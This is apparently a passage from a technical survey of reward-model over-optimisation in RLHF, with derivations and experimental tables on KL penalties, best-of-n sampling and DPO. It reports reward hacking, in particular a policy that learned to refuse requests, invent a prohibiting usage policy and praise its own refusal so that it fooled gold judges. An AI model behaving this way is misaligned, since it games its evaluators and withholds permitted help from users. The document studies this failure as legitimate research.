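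More labelled comparisons also helped, though no simple formula described the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons were no better than one pass, but one pass over 8,000 different comparisons was clearly better.

Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the initial slope $a$ to noise, and most of the coefficient $b$ to failures on responses unlike the training data. They reason that independent, normally distributed noise slows the rise of true reward but never reverses it. This interpretation is reasonable, but they did not test it separately.

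### The divergence of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling trains no policy, but its KL divergence has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the fraction of the reference's responses that score below a given response. For a single sample $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of $n$ samples it has density $nu^{n-1}$. This density is also the ratio of the response's probability under best-of-$n$ to its reference probability, so

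$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(n\,u^{n-1})\big]=\ln n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u]=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step holds because $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$ samples. The KL divergence is 1.4 nats for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Each further nat requires almost three times as many samples.

The formula assumes that no single response has appreciable probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with the exact divergence for finite sets of responses. As the number of samples grows, the exact value levels off but the formula keeps growing. With ten equally likely responses, for example, the divergence cannot exceed $\ln 10\approx2.3$ nats, but the formula gives 3.6 for 100 samples.

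### Why KL does not compare methods

In these experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference policy in KL divergence than best-of-$n$ did for the same change in reward, whether the reward rose or fell. Best-of-$n$ stays close to the reference by construction. PPO starts each update from the previous policy, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement is unrelated to reward. For example, a policy could adopt a different but equally good style, which would increase the divergence without changing either reward.

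Even exact methods can differ in true reward at the same divergence. The table shows the results of applying best-of-$n$ to the earlier three-response example, in which the reward model badly overrates the rarest response.

| Samples | Exact KL | True reward, best-of-$n$ | True reward, KL-regularised optimum at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.71 | −0.09 |
| 32 | 1.58 | 0.17 | −0.50 |
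| 100 | 2.72 | −0.90 | −1.13 |

The KL-regularised optimum always has a higher learned reward than best-of-$n$ at a given divergence, but here it does so by making the overrated response much more likely. At 0.87 nats it multiplies that response's probability by 28, whereas best-of-7 cannot multiply any probability by more than 7. Best-of-$n$ has this advantage only for this kind of error, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

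"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" advises against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when the paper plotted true reward against learned reward instead of KL divergence.

### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with KL penalties of several strengths, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, not on the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty made the divergence level off sooner, so the policy ended at a point that an unpenalised run had passed through earlier.

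Theory predicts this for exact optimisation because, as an earlier section showed, stopping a run that has only a moving reference and choosing a fixed $\beta$ both pick a policy from the same family. The experiment differed from the theory in one respect, which was that penalised runs had a higher learned reward than unpenalised ones at the same divergence. The extra learned reward brought no measurable gain in true reward.

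If the finding holds generally, a penalty cannot raise the best true reward a developer could reach by stopping training at the right time. It could still be useful when nobody knows where true reward peaks, because a run that settles at a moderate divergence does less damage. Gao and colleagues warned, however, that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". PPO's clipping also slows the policy's movement. It seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

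### Later tests with trained policies

Later experiments disagree about the penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, support the early result. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold judge and trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on its labels. The smaller judge scored responses without writing out any reasoning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B against this judge with $\beta$ set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. The policy showed the same over-optimisation at every setting when the gold judge scored it. A large enough $\beta$ must keep any policy close to the reference policy, so the result applies only to this range. Their formula also puts the penalty in the loss, where it can be weak against rare, overrated responses, depending on the estimator.

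Ackermann and colleagues found that a KL penalty clearly helped on general instructions. Besides the 3B result given earlier, they report that the penalty raised the win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% at 0.5B and from 21.7% to 27.6% at 1.5B. At 0.5B, training without the penalty produced no improvement over the initial model. They stopped every run early, based on its win rate in training, which suggests that the penalty does more than stop training sooner.

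The difference may come from the algorithm. Ackermann and colleagues made one update per batch of samples, so PPO's clipping had no effect, and an explicit penalty may have restrained the policy as clipping already did in Gao and colleagues' runs. Reference resets also succeeded in the same project, which is further evidence that distance from the reference does not determine true reward by itself.

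*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which also uses a gold reward model, gives weaker evidence for a penalty. It swept $\beta$ from 0 to 0.2 and selected 0.01 for Pythia 1B and 0.1 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Lambert goes further and writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence, although training may take longer to reach that divergence. This contradicts Gao and colleagues' finding. It seems likely that the penalty sometimes does more than act as early stopping, but the size of the benefit depends on the training setup.

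A penalty can also hurt when the reference is worse than the policy that training would otherwise reach. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies small problems in which the checker accepts some wrong answers. In one setting, training without a penalty made these answers rarer than they were among the base model's accepted answers. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 restored the base model's mixture of correct and wrong answers and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other settings, training made the wrong answers more common, so a pull towards the base model's mixture would help.

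### When the policy fools the gold model

In all these experiments, the gold model's score stands in for what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend. Liu and colleagues show how serious this mismatch can be in their other experiments, where they trained policies against judges that reason before scoring, with no KL penalty. The gold judge's scores rose throughout training, so by the usual measure there was no over-optimisation.

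A Llama-3.1-8B policy learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and then praise its own refusal. All of the more than 100 responses inspected used this strategy. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which rated the Llama policy's creative writing above a baseline model's about 90% of the time. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the strategy did not help.

A rising gold score is therefore weak evidence of real improvement once a policy has trained for long enough, though a falling one is still a useful warning. A second model, the usual substitute for people, is most likely to fail when it shares the first model's weaknesses. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues that stays closer to human judgement. They split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to test it. This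 reveals errors that differ between the halves, but any bias that labellers share would affect both models.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found much the same curves with direct preference optimisation (DPO), even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ and three losses: DPO, IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

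As the divergence from the reference grew, the win rate rose and then fell for all three losses. With a weak penalty, the models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO was the least affected of the three losses.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the shape of their best-of-$n$ curve, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ grows, but they don't determine the exact formula.

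Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the DPO loss, which only weakly constrains responses outside the dataset, as described earlier. They also checked whether training statistics could warn of the problem. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had much relation to the win rate, so a developer could not have used them to find where the win rate peaked.

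### Fresh comparisons

A developer can also collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies if $k$ rounds of this divide the distance $d$ equally and the coefficients stay the same:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d+b\ln k).$$

Under this formula, the highest achievable true reward grows in proportion to $k$. This growth cannot continue for long, so the researchers expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

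Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, much smaller reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and a small amount remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was safest, because policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

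### How much divergence the data can support

None of these curves tells a developer how the best divergence depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a simple answer. Suppose the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. The reference policy chooses among suitable responses without knowing their rewards. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $\kappa$, no policy can gain more than

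$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\kappa,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof has two parts. The limit from $\kappa$ follows from the inequality behind the worst-case guarantee for KL penalties. With the true reward in place of the reward error, it bounds the gain by

$$\beta\kappa+\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{(r-\mu)/\beta}\big]\;\le\;\beta\kappa+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

for every positive $\beta$, where $\mu$ is the average reward. The right-hand side is smallest at $\beta=\sigma/\sqrt{2\kappa}$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\kappa}$.

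The limit from $M$ follows from counting the different responses in the comparisons. There are at most $2M$, and on average at most $2pM$ of them suit the prompt. The data contain no evidence that any other response is better than average. The best policy can therefore do no better than pick the highest of about $2pM$ normal draws, which on average exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$ when $2pM$ is large.

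A policy can come close to this upper bound if every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses is compared, which gives a complete ranking. The policy draws up to $e^\kappa$ suitable responses from this group and keeps the highest-ranked one, which is best-of-$n$ sampling within the budget. For large budgets and datasets, the result is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the bound. The same law holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, though the guarantee may need more data.

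The theorem predicts that the expected true reward levels off rather than falls as optimisation increases. In the construction, the learned reward is each response's expected true reward given the comparisons, so optimising it harder never lowers the expected true reward. A fitted neural network doesn't guarantee this, so optimising against one can lower the true reward, which may explain the decline seen in experiments.

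### Testing the data law

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and evaluated each reward model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. For every $M$ they recorded the highest true reward reached at any strength of optimisation, then fitted a constant plus a multiple of each candidate function. The table gives the share of variance that each fit explained.

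| Reward model | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | $\ln M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-$n$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

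The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. They barely distinguish $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from $\ln M$, because over this range $\sqrt{\ln M}$ departs from a straight line in $\ln M$ by only about 4% of its total rise. With exact labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted the two larger reward models better by a statistically significant margin. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones, $\ln M$ fitted the smallest model slightly better.

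No policy was trained, since tilting only reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses. The larger datasets contained more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment measures the value of covering more prompts, not of collecting more labels per prompt. Rewards were not quite normally distributed on the four prompts examined, though earlier measurements suggest that the rewards of ordinary responses rarely have the heavy tails that would invalidate the theory.

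### Setting the budget

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows like $\ln(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. In best-of-$n$ sampling, $n$ could grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. With $p=0.01$, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the upper bound on the gain by only 20%. If the learned rewards are roughly normal, the $\beta$ that matches this budget should fall by about a sixth. A large new dataset is therefore not a reason to weaken the penalty drastically.

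The law gives how the budget grows but not how large it is, since nobody knows $p$ for a real set of prompts. A developer could locate the peak in a small run, using fresh human judgements, and extrapolate from there. The small run and the larger one would have to use the same training algorithm, because PPO can use several nats where best-of-$n$ uses one.

Extrapolating to a different model is riskier. Gao and colleagues' two policies peaked at nearly the same divergence, but *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports a less regular pattern when an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty. Pythia 2.8B over-optimised severely at divergences that caused no immediate collapse in the 1B and 6.9B models.

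The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons does not reliably predict how well it withstands optimisation either. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well. But Liu and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges whose agreement with the gold judge was almost the same, 85.1 and 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect, and got very different results. Gold scores collapsed for policies trained against the first judge but were high for those trained against the second, in at least one case because the policy had learned the fake refusals.
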